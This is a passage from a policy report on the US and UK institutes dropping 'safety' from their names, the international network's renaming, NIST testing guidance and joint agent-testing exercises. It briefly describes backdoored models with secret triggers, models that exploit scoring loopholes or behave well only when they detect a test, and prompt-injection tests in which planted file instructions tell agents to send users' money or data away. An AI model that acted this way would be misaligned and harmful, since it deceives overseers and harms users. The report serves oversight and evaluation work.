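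Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate in these tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He didn't define "demonstrable", but it most naturally means that a tester can show the danger with a model that exists today. For example, a tester can give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether the model writes a working attack. Testers can't run this kind of test on a future system that might escape human control.

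However, the word "demonstrable" excludes less than it seems to. The British institute measures whether today's models can complete steps towards copying themselves, so part of the loss-of-control problem is demonstrable. Bias is demonstrable too. Smith and her colleagues at Berkeley tested ChatGPT with ten varieties of English and found its replies 25 per cent worse for demeaning content when users wrote in a variety other than standard American or British English. The center's focus on weapons and hacking comes from Lutnick's three examples rather than from the adjective, and the words "such as" leave his successors free to add others.

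Two of the tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI would compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, track the adoption of foreign AI, and assess international competition. "Adversary" is a political label, and Lutnick named no country, but the center's first published tests under this heading were of Chinese models. Much of this work is closer to market intelligence than to safety research, since officials would learn from it who is ahead and whose products are spreading.

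CAISI would also look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software for nearly everyone but insert a flaw whenever a request mentions a particular government agency. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably see nothing wrong.

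*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why this is difficult for any testing body. A model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. CAISI can therefore find a backdoor by watching how a model behaves, but it can't rule one out that way. The paper argues that testers also need to examine a model's internal computations. Researchers face the same difficulty when they look for hidden aims in American models. Work on backdoors could therefore help with this older safety problem, although Lutnick assigned it only for adversaries' systems.

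He also told CAISI to develop tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This largely continued earlier work, since the US AISI had set up a task force with several of the same departments in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks.

CAISI's last task, which has the least precedent, was to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Nextgov described this as a new international focus. Under Biden, the institute's officials had talked to allied governments about common ground rules for companies that operate worldwide, but Lutnick wanted the center to take the companies' side against some of those governments.

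Opposing foreign regulations fits poorly with the rest of the list. Other countries accept NIST's measurements largely because they regard the agency as neutral, and Whitford noted that it has long guarded its reputation for being apolitical. A foreign regulator has good reason to be more sceptical of a CAISI evaluation if CAISI also has orders to oppose that regulator's rules.

| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
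|---|---|---|---|
| Tests under voluntary agreements | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Risks to national security | Yes | Yes, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Kept |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safety, security and testing | For security | Kept, but narrower |
| Public safety and individual rights | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |
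| International work | Cooperation on AI safety | Opposing foreign regulation | Replaced |
| Adversaries' AI and international competition | Not among its stated goals | Two of the six tasks | Added |
| Dominance of international standards | No | Yes | Added |

"Dropped" here means only that Lutnick left the subject off his list. Other parts of NIST also work on AI, and some could continue working on the subject.

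### How a voluntary standard affects companies

Private organisations write most American standards, through committees of companies, universities and government agencies. NIST contributes measurements, expertise and sometimes the first draft. It doesn't license AI products or fine the companies that make them.

NIST uses what it calls "zero drafts" to help develop standards for testing AI systems. According to its May 2026 description of the method, NIST gathers contributions from interested organisations, produces a preliminary standard that is as thorough as possible, and submits it to the private standards process. A committee there can rewrite the text, and it publishes a standard once its members broadly agree. Companies can choose whether to follow the standard. NIST also issues guidelines under its own name, usually after publishing a draft and revising it in response to public comments.

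Ignoring a standard can still be expensive, even if no regulator enforces it. Suppose a standard describes how to test whether an AI agent leaks customers' data. A bank can require that test in its contracts, and an insurer can ask for the result before setting a premium. If data leaks anyway, a court may treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Like any other customer, the federal government can choose which AI models to buy, and it has more money to spend. In July 2025 the Trump administration directed agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Applying this rule fairly requires deciding how to measure a model's ideological bias, and NIST specializes in measurement.

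Abroad, standards matter because they affect how easily companies can sell their products. In the European Union, a company that follows the officially recognised standards for AI is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should generally base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. If an international committee adopts a method that American companies already use, those companies can sell in many countries with little extra work, while their competitors have to adapt. So "dominance" of standards is valuable even to a government that dislikes regulation. But the other committee members have to agree, and the United States has given them less reason to by announcing that it intends to dominate.

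### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan expanded CAISI's work on both testing and standards. The center was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, build and maintain those evaluations with other agencies, and examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. It would also work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to incident-response standards and plans.

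The plan also made CAISI a partner in a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. This is one of CAISI's smaller assignments but the most surprising. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and control means keeping a system within limits even if it works against its operators. Both are core subjects of AI safety research. The White House was mainly concerned that armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems, but the research would also be useful to anyone worried about loss of control.

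A day after the plan appeared, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office and one of the plan's main architects, described a different future for the agency. He told a technology trade association that Biden's officials had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He objected to "x-risk evals", or tests for threats to humanity's existence. He said NIST should go "back to basics" and develop standards and measurement methods, and that industry could then run all the evaluations it wanted.

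Kratsios's account of the institute's history is questionable. When the US AISI and the British institute jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, they examined help with biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Most of that would qualify as "demonstrable" under Lutnick's list. Kratsios also disagreed about the center's purpose with Lutnick, who had told it seven weeks earlier to lead evaluations. Kratsios's point about measurement is stronger, because two laboratories can now test the same model for the same danger and get different results if they write the questions differently or give the model different tools. A common method would make their results comparable.

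Brookings reported that the plan also required NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Many companies use this voluntary guide to organise their own checks on AI. The instruction went to NIST as a whole, but it takes the same approach as the March agreement and is better documented.

### Guidance on testing and AI agents

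CAISI inherited a series of guidance documents numbered NIST AI 800. The US AISI published a draft of the first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025, days before Trump took office. It advises developers on how to predict, measure and reduce the chance that people will use their models to cause serious harm. Many people would call such misuse a security problem, though the institute still had "safety" in its name when it published the guidance.

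The next two documents, from early 2026, are about how to test models well. NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics. A model's score on a fixed set of questions shows how it did on those questions, but a buyer usually wants to know how it would do on similar ones, and that estimate has a wider margin of error. Both documents apply equally to tests for weapons knowledge and for bank customer service. They are close to what Kratsios had asked for, and a safety researcher would find little in them to object to.

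In February 2026 CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending messages, running programs or buying things. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open technical protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity. For example, an online shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. A standard for this would make agents more useful and harder to abuse, so at least in this case, setting standards would also support innovation.

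Loss of control returned to the center's work as a security issue in January 2026, when CAISI asked the public for information about securing AI agents. Most of its questions concerned attackers, who might plant instructions on a web page that an agent reads or corrupt the data used to train it. But it also asked about models that pursue the wrong objective even though no one has tampered with them. Under the technical definitions this is a safety problem, but CAISI treated it as a security problem, much as Kyle had in his letter to Parliament. This was only a request for information, whereas the British institute had been publishing its own studies of the subject for more than a year.

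The consortium dropped "safety" from its name almost a year after the institute did. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to the Action Plan's recommendation that the group develop measurement methods to "promote the development of AI".

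NIST was vague about how much would change. It promised to continue "some" of the previous work in its announcement, but "much" of it on its Q&A page. The six new task groups suggest that "much" is more accurate. They cover testing, the annotation of risks, evaluation methods, documentation, the limitations of generative AI, and chemical and biological security. NIST revived the last of these groups from the old consortium.

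The group on generative AI has "Bias Effects" in its title, and its subjects include misinformation, one of the words the White House had told NIST to delete from its risk framework. Discrimination is not among its listed subjects. The group works with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST can apparently still study misinformation that might mislead those analysts.

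FedScoop pointed out that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since it was founded. Without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether the March 2025 agreement changed what members studied.

### Whether the mission survived

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the June announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, said it continued the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He credited support from both parties, industry groups and the public, and said the remaining problem was to give the center enough resources and authority.

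The task list mostly supports what Carson said about testing, the part of the institute his group cared about most. But he had a reason to be generous, because the institute had come close to deep cuts a few months earlier. An advocate who wanted it to survive would be unlikely to encourage the administration to see it as Biden's project. The same release pointed out that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun in Trump's first term. Industry's support is also unsurprising, since companies gained a single office to deal with and no new duties.

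A month later, Carvão and two Harvard students, Yashiro and Jeloka, took the opposite view in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025). They argued that the government's priorities had moved from reducing long-term risks and serving the public to speed and competitiveness. They accepted that security is easier to define and measure than safety, but thought it too narrow, because "safety" also commits an institution to consider slow or distant harms.

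One part of Lutnick's plan likely came from OpenAI. In March, the company had proposed that the government remake the institute as a single "front door" for AI companies, and in June Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The two ideas are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show that speed had replaced scrutiny. Testers also need a way to reach companies, and a company that comes to CAISI for help with the government may be more willing to let it examine a model.

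Carvão and colleagues also analysed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. About 94 per cent of the civil society groups that responded emphasised the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41 per cent of the large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer limits. This shows that the administration's priorities differed from those of the part of the organised public that submitted comments. It is weak evidence about CAISI, because people were commenting on national AI policy three months before the center existed.

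Their best evidence is Lutnick's task list, which dropped public safety and individual rights and made promoting American technology abroad an official duty. Carson was right about most of the testing, but Carvão and colleagues were right about its purpose. The same test of a model's hacking ability can warn the public, reassure customers or compare the model with a Chinese one, and the list gives much more space to the last two uses.

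Seth and Sankarapu go further and treat the British and American renamings as part of a "verification retreat", in which governments increasingly demand assurances about catastrophic risks while the means of checking those assurances weaken. They concede that outside testing of models' behaviour has grown, citing the British institute as one example. They see the retreat in large AI companies other than Anthropic, which have scaled back their most ambitious attempts to explain models' inner workings, and in government institutes, which have narrowed their remits and their public message.

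Their argument about the limits of testing doesn't depend on the renamings, which take up only a few sentences, and they don't compare the institutes' tasks or results before and after. They are right about the public message, but the American record on testing is mixed at worst. CAISI kept biological and chemical weapons in its remit, and these are among the most catastrophic risks that anyone tests for. It also kept the voluntary agreements that allow tests before release. Loss of control was not one of the three kinds of risk in the 2024 American strategy, so its absence from Lutnick's list is less of a retreat than it would have been in Britain.

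### Differences from the British case

Carson had reacted to the British change in almost the same way as he later did to the American one. In February 2025, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, he said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." But Kyle replaced one kind of protection with another, and his institute still exists to study harm. "Standards" and "innovation" don't refer to harm, so the American name would suit a body that tested for chemical weapons as well as one that only helped companies sell software.

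Kyle openly excluded bias, while American officials made no such announcement. NIST changed the meaning of "bias" in its agreement with its partners, and the public learned of the change from the press.

The biggest difference is in the treatment of loss of control. The Center for AI Policy feared that a renamed institute would neglect the subject, which proved wrong in Britain but fits Lutnick's list of tasks much better. No task on the list covered an American model acting against its developers' intentions, and the center's later work on the subject came from a supporting role in DARPA's programme and a question about the security of agents.

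## The international network drops "safety institutes" from its name

After June 2025, neither the British nor the American body had "safety" in its name, but both still belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the Network's ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Kyle and Lutnick had each renamed their own country's body by announcement, but renaming the Network required several governments to agree, and some of them had blocked a new name five months earlier.

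### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network goes back to the AI Seoul Summit, the second in the series that began at Bletchley Park. On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the short *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They wanted an international network to speed up this science, and they listed what its members might share: information about models' capabilities and risks, evaluations, data sets, and the monitoring of AI harms and "safety incidents". They also hoped to promote international standards, so standards were part of the plan well before Lutnick emphasized them.

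Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become initial members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya joined without having signed. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the launch in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists what the members brought with them, including more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, the results of a first joint test, and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they chose four areas of work:

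- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems;
- testing, including joint tests and common best practices;
- guidance, for example on how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, meaning that countries at all levels of development should get information and tools they can use.

Each of the four included the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything. The list no longer included monitoring incidents, which the leaders had mentioned in Seoul. In practice, the members divided the work into three tracks, on AI-generated content, testing, and risk assessment, according to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute.

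### Who wanted the new name

For part of 2025 the Network had no working chair. The United States held the position first, through Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AISI, who resigned after President Trump took office. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025) reports that the members met in Vancouver in July and elected Ilott, who would start in November.

Goo also gave the most detailed account of the argument over the name. In Vancouver, the United States proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards", and Britain proposed "Security". Each country proposed the word it had just given its own institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name, and the members postponed the decision until their next meeting, in San Diego.

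Goo's article should be read with some caution because it also places the Paris summit in May instead of February. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) supports the outline of Goo's account. The members discussed a new name after the British and American institutes changed theirs, but did not approve it because some members objected. Yoo's source was Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of the Korean institute, whom Goo also quoted. Both articles may therefore rest on his account of the meeting, and his institute was among those that objected.

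In October, Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that the institutes were moving away from theoretical threats posed by the models and towards security risks such as malicious use. The British government had explained its own institute's new name in similar terms in February.

The members met in San Diego in the first week of December, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. On 8 December, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) revealed the new name, citing a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK institute issued a statement the same day, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The official press release followed on 9 December.

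Kim confirmed the change in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), and said the members needed to align their priorities with a year of rapid change in AI. Yoo also wrote that the decision followed "UK-led calls" to drop the old label. So there is decent evidence that Britain led the push and that the United States had wanted a change since July at the latest. Nobody has published an account of who suggested "measurement, evaluation and science", or of why Japan, Singapore and South Korea gave way.

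The new name is most likely a compromise, though this is an inference. It includes neither the American word nor the British one, so the other members did not have to adopt another country's slogan. Measurement is also a subject on which these governments can agree. The European Union's AI Office enforces a law on AI, while CAISI has orders to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, but they can agree on how to run a test even if they disagree about what a government should do about the result.

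Another guess is that the members dropped "safety" to keep the United States interested. The timing fits, since the United States took no part in the Network's joint test of July 2025 but then hosted the December meeting. However, the published accounts contain no report that Washington threatened to leave or made the name a condition of staying.

Britain took over as "Network Coordinator", apparently a more modest title than the chair Ilott had won in July. The government said the coordinator would help shape work on rigorous measurement, and the institute later added that it would lead the drafting of best-practice documents in 2026. Neither description mentioned authority over the other members.

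Some official sources have since confused this history. *JAI-Trust* (Murakami, 2026), a set of slides by the director of Japan's institute, dates the new name to February 2026, probably because the Network published its first list of agreed practices that month. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), an Australian government page, now applies the new name to a test from July 2025. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (NIST, 2026) states that CAISI founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI existed.

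### The words in four documents

Four documents show how the members' language changed: the November 2024 mission statement; the December 2025 press release, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*; the February 2026 list of agreed practices, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*; and an account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

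The counts below include headings and plurals, but not related words such as "safe" or "evaluator". The "outside names" counts exclude words in the names of institutes, the Network and other documents.

| Document | "Safety" | "Safety" outside names | "Risk" | "Measurement" | "Evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement, November 2024 | 16 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Press release, December 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
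| Agreed practices, February 2026 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Account from Seoul, July 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 |

In 2024 the members wrote that their institutes existed to "advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks" of advanced systems, and suggest ways to reduce harm. They mentioned evaluation in passing, as one of the institutes' activities and as a source of results to share.

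The December release uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name, which appears twice. The British government wrote that the science of measurement and evaluation had to keep pace with the technology, and that public trust would lead to adoption, jobs and new businesses. It didn't mention risk, harm or anything else that could go wrong with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the Network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress".

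The February document is more technical. The members agreed on eight practices, including stating an evaluation's purpose in advance, reporting methods so that others can repeat the work, and giving the uncertainty of results. They also listed five open questions, starting with "Should evaluations use 'risk models'?" All four uses of "risk" in the document come from this question.

They define a risk model as a theory of how the characteristic a test measures could lead to real-world harm. If a model scores well at writing persuasive emails in Swahili, for example, a risk model might connect that score to fraud by setting out who would send such emails, what has stopped them so far, and how many more victims they could reach with the model's help. Without these steps, the score shows only how well the model writes. Some participants in San Diego saw this link to harm as the great advantage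 of risk models. Others replied that "evaluations do not always measure risk", as when a tester runs a public benchmark to compare products.

The second group has a point, since measuring how well a model does algebra doesn't require a theory of harm. But the question only makes sense for a group that also measures AI for reasons other than risk. The members would hardly have raised it in 2024, when understanding risks was part of their stated purpose and risk assessment was one of the three tracks.

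The question was still open in July. By then three institutes had published papers on items from the February list. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first with limited money and time. None of the three addressed whether to use risk models. The word "risk" appears only once in the July document, in reference to the Singaporean paper's advice on identifying the relevant risks. "Safety" appears four times, once in the Network's old name, twice in the Singapore institute's name and once in the Canadian institute's.

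The four documents belong to different genres, which limits the comparison. A guide to running tests will use "evaluation" more often than a founding statement, and it can cover dangerous subjects without the word "safety". The Canadian paper, for instance, advises evaluators to withhold data sets about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The mission statement and the press release make the fairest comparison, because the members used both to tell the public what the Network was for. Between those two, "safety" outside names fell from ten uses to none, and "risk" from seven to none.

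### NIST's vocabulary and the first guidance

NIST had used the word "measurement" for years. By June 2021 it had a programme called AI Measurement and Evaluation, which developed metrics and contributed to standards (NIST, 2021). CAISI's researchers later used the phrase "AI measurement science", which *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, defines as the scientific study of the methods people use to assess AI systems' properties and impacts. The Network's new name also includes "measurement" and "evaluation", though this doesn't prove that the members took the words from the NIST programme. The UK institute had called its own tests "evaluations" since 2023, so the new name contained terms familiar to both leading members.

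The British and the Americans announced the February list in different terms. UK AISI wrote that shared methods would build trust and support "confident adoption". NIST wrote that CAISI took part in the Network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to advocate for American interests there. NIST's announcement did not use the words "safety" or "risk". It claimed some credit for the list's contents, saying that the members' preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts".

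NIST had good grounds for this. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it released NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the list appeared. The February list covers many of the same topics. Other members probably had more influence on one item, the agreement that evaluators should test models in different languages and cultures, which had been a theme of the Network's joint tests since early 2025.

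The debt to NIST is plainest in the Network's first best-practice guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the members completed in time for the Seoul meeting. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI models they did not build, and named NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable document they were building on. Its two main parts have nearly the same headings as the first two parts of NIST's draft. The members also took three principles for designing a test from NIST:

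- comparability, so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the grading;
- external validity, so that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model;
- cost control, so that the number of questions and attempts fits the budget.

They repeatedly refer the reader to NIST for further detail. They left out NIST's third subject, the interpretation of results, where governments would be most likely to disagree.

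Other members supplied a good deal of the content. The clearest example is capability elicitation, which means adjusting a model's instructions and settings to find out what it can do. NIST calls this "performance optimisation", but the Network kept the UK institute's term and its method of dividing the test questions into three groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might try out ideas on 3, refine the instructions on 72, and use the last 25 only for the final score. Tuning the instructions on the same questions that produce the score would overstate the model's ability. The members also recommend British and Singaporean testing software and cite a Singaporean guide for practical advice.

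The guidance covers only tests that software can grade, mostly tests of capability. The members excluded attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The excluded tests are some of the most important for misuse and loss of control. For example, a model that knows how to copy itself is worrying mainly if it has some tendency to do so, which a capability test can't detect.

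The members had a practical reason to start with automated tests, since new evaluators will probably run those first. They may cover other kinds of testing later, and they have promised particular attention to AI agents next. For now, the Network's only formal guidance is on testing that a company choosing a chatbot needs as much as a government worried about weapons does. In one example, a business evaluating a hiring tool has to decide whether to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones. Hiring tools are a standard example of AI discrimination, but the members don't mention that here, and their only explicit warning about bias concerns the grader.

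Some of the advice would still interest safety researchers. The members warn that models may exploit loopholes to raise their scores without solving the task, and may change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test. A model may detect a test without mentioning it. This is a serious problem for researchers studying loss of control, because a system could behave well only while people are checking. It can also make measurements less accurate, which is the concern the guidance raises.

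### What the members call their own institutes

The old name never described all ten members. When the network launched in 2024, six had or were setting up a body with "safety" in its name. By the end of 2025 the number had fallen to five, because Britain and the United States had dropped the word and Australia had adopted it.

| Member | Body in 2026 | Founded or announced | "Safety" in the name |
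|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | Never had it |
| France | INESIA | Early 2025 | "Sécurité" |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Yes |
| Kenya | No institute in Murakami's list | – | – |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Yes |
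| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Dropped, February 2025 |
| United States | CAISI, then CAISSI from autumn 2026 | November 2023 | Dropped, June 2025 |

Australia is the most telling case because its government chose the word "safety" after both leading institutes had dropped it. It announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, about a week before the San Diego meeting, according to planning papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Officials wanted the institute to monitor, test and share information about AI's "capabilities, risks and harms". In the ministerial announcement on the department's website, the government promised to help hold AI companies to legal standards of fairness and transparency. It also named the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a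 partner, two weeks before the network dropped that name.

South Korea's institute has its name set in law. According to the OECD, the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI Safety Institute. Slides by Korea AISI (2025) quote the relevant article, which refers to AI's risks to people's lives, bodies and property. A Korean minister who wanted to change the name, as Kyle did in the UK, would probably have to change the statute. Korea AISI also kept using the Network's old name, writing of "the AI Safety Institute network" in a report on trends in mid-2026.

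Japan kept the name "safety institute" but gave its institute more of the duties that the British and American governments had emphasised. In December 2025 the prime minister called for it to grow towards 200 people, on a par with Britain's, and told ministers to take every precaution on "AI security". Murakami's slides describe a first increase from about 30 people to about 60, and a revised mission under which the institute would help lead international standards, make Japanese industry more competitive, and prevent threats to national security.

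Japan's institute did all this without narrowing its definition. Murakami lists six elements of AI safety: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The list still includes fairness, whereas Kyle excluded bias when he changed the British name. The institute's annual review from March 2026 is titled *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). A government can evidently do more work on security and standards without removing "safety" from its institute's name.

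Both terms were also used on a smaller scale in January 2026, when the US State Department convened a four-day exchange on "AI Security" at South Korea's AI Safety Institute. The institute reported that about 30 of its people and 11 Americans discussed AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the participants visited a Korean defence research agency.

France's institute is hard to classify by name. INESIA stands for *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, and *sécurité* can mean either "security" or "safety". The UK institute's website gives the name in English as "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security", but the Canadian AI Safety Institute's official French name uses *sécurité* for "safety". France founded INESIA on 31 January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*,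 two weeks before Kyle's speech, so the name predates Britain's switch to "security". INESIA also had "evaluation" in its name ten months before the Network did.

India, which is outside the Network, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. So far, only Britain and the United States, which have unusual weight in the Network, have dropped "safety" from the names of their national institutes.

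### Joint testing

The Network held all three of its joint tests before it changed its name. Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States led the first, in November 2024, on a version of Meta's Llama 3 model, according to Korea AISI's slides. The second, in February 2025, tested models in different languages. The third, in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third test, every member except the United States. Japan AISI's notice, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, mentions ten countries, but the full report on the third test also lists nine.

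Singapore led the half of the third test that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two AI models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email, so that nothing the agents did could affect real people. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The remaining tasks involved no bad intentions. For example, a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password.

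The password task tests safety in the strict sense, while the planted instruction tests security. The members combined both in one measure of whether an agent behaved safely.

The agents did badly, passing about 40 per cent of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In the earlier test, which used ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates had reached about 99 per cent, but the two tests used different models and topics, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The testers also had two AI models grade the agents' behaviour. Their grades differed from human judgements in about 23 per cent of cases for one grader and 28 per cent for the other, and were too lenient in most languages. The Network drew on this finding in its later guidance, which tells evaluators to check automated grades against human ones.

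Britain led the other half of the test, in which the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two more models a set of hacking exercises. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes, though the testers warned that stronger models might benefit. They also found software faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed, so the test itself may have caused some of the failures. Mistakes like these give the Network a real reason to work on measurement, because a government that relied on such a score without checking it could think a model was less dangerous than it was.

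The members published the full report in January 2026 with the Network's new name on the cover, but Seah and colleagues still call the project an exercise on "agentic safety" and ask how safe models are as agents.

Neither the February list nor the July account mentions a fourth joint test. Since the renaming, the Network's shared output has consisted of meetings and documents about method, whereas in its first year it ran three tests in nine months. Smaller groups of members do test together. The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer service tasks and found that an agent could finish a job correctly and still mishandle private data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

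The closest partnership is still between Britain and the United States. Their institutes, then under their old names, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. NIST lists another joint test in the summer of 2026, after both had been renamed. The institutes have also co-written a paper on how to analyse the records of AI tests, which the Network's guidance recommends.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) had given reasons to expect this pattern. Britain and the United States are home to frontier AI companies, so their institutes have much better access to new models than the other members. Thurnherr argued that they could safely share standards and software for evaluation with the whole Network. Detailed test methods needed more care, because a leak could show attackers how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Pre-release test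 results were too sensitive to share with every member by default, because companies might stop cooperating, but two trusted allies might still exchange them.

By mid-2026 the work was divided roughly along these lines, with all ten members sharing methods and pairs of members running joint tests. Thurnherr's reasons, confidentiality and the companies' trust, would have applied equally under the old name. The arrangement gives a country such as Kenya good instructions for testing AI models, but no assurance that it will learn what the British and Americans find in a new model before its people start using it.

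## US government evaluations of Chinese AI models

Lutnick's instruction to assess "adversary" AI led CAISI to publish five assessments between September 2025 and July 2026, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them privately, so the developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them.

CAISI tested the models' resistance to agent hijacking, which uses planted instructions like those in the Network's third joint test, and to jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get around the model's refusals.

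| Model and date of report | American models compared | Capability | Cost | Malicious instructions | Chinese government narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | One American model 35% cheaper | Much weaker than American models | Four times as many |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind in hacking and software, strong in maths | Not reported | Not reported | Frequent in Chinese, rarer in other languages |
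| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | About 6 months behind, 4 in hacking | Not reported | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with Britain) | The best American models at hacking | Well behind in hacking | Not reported | Did not refuse to help with hacking | Not reported |

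### DeepSeek in September 2025

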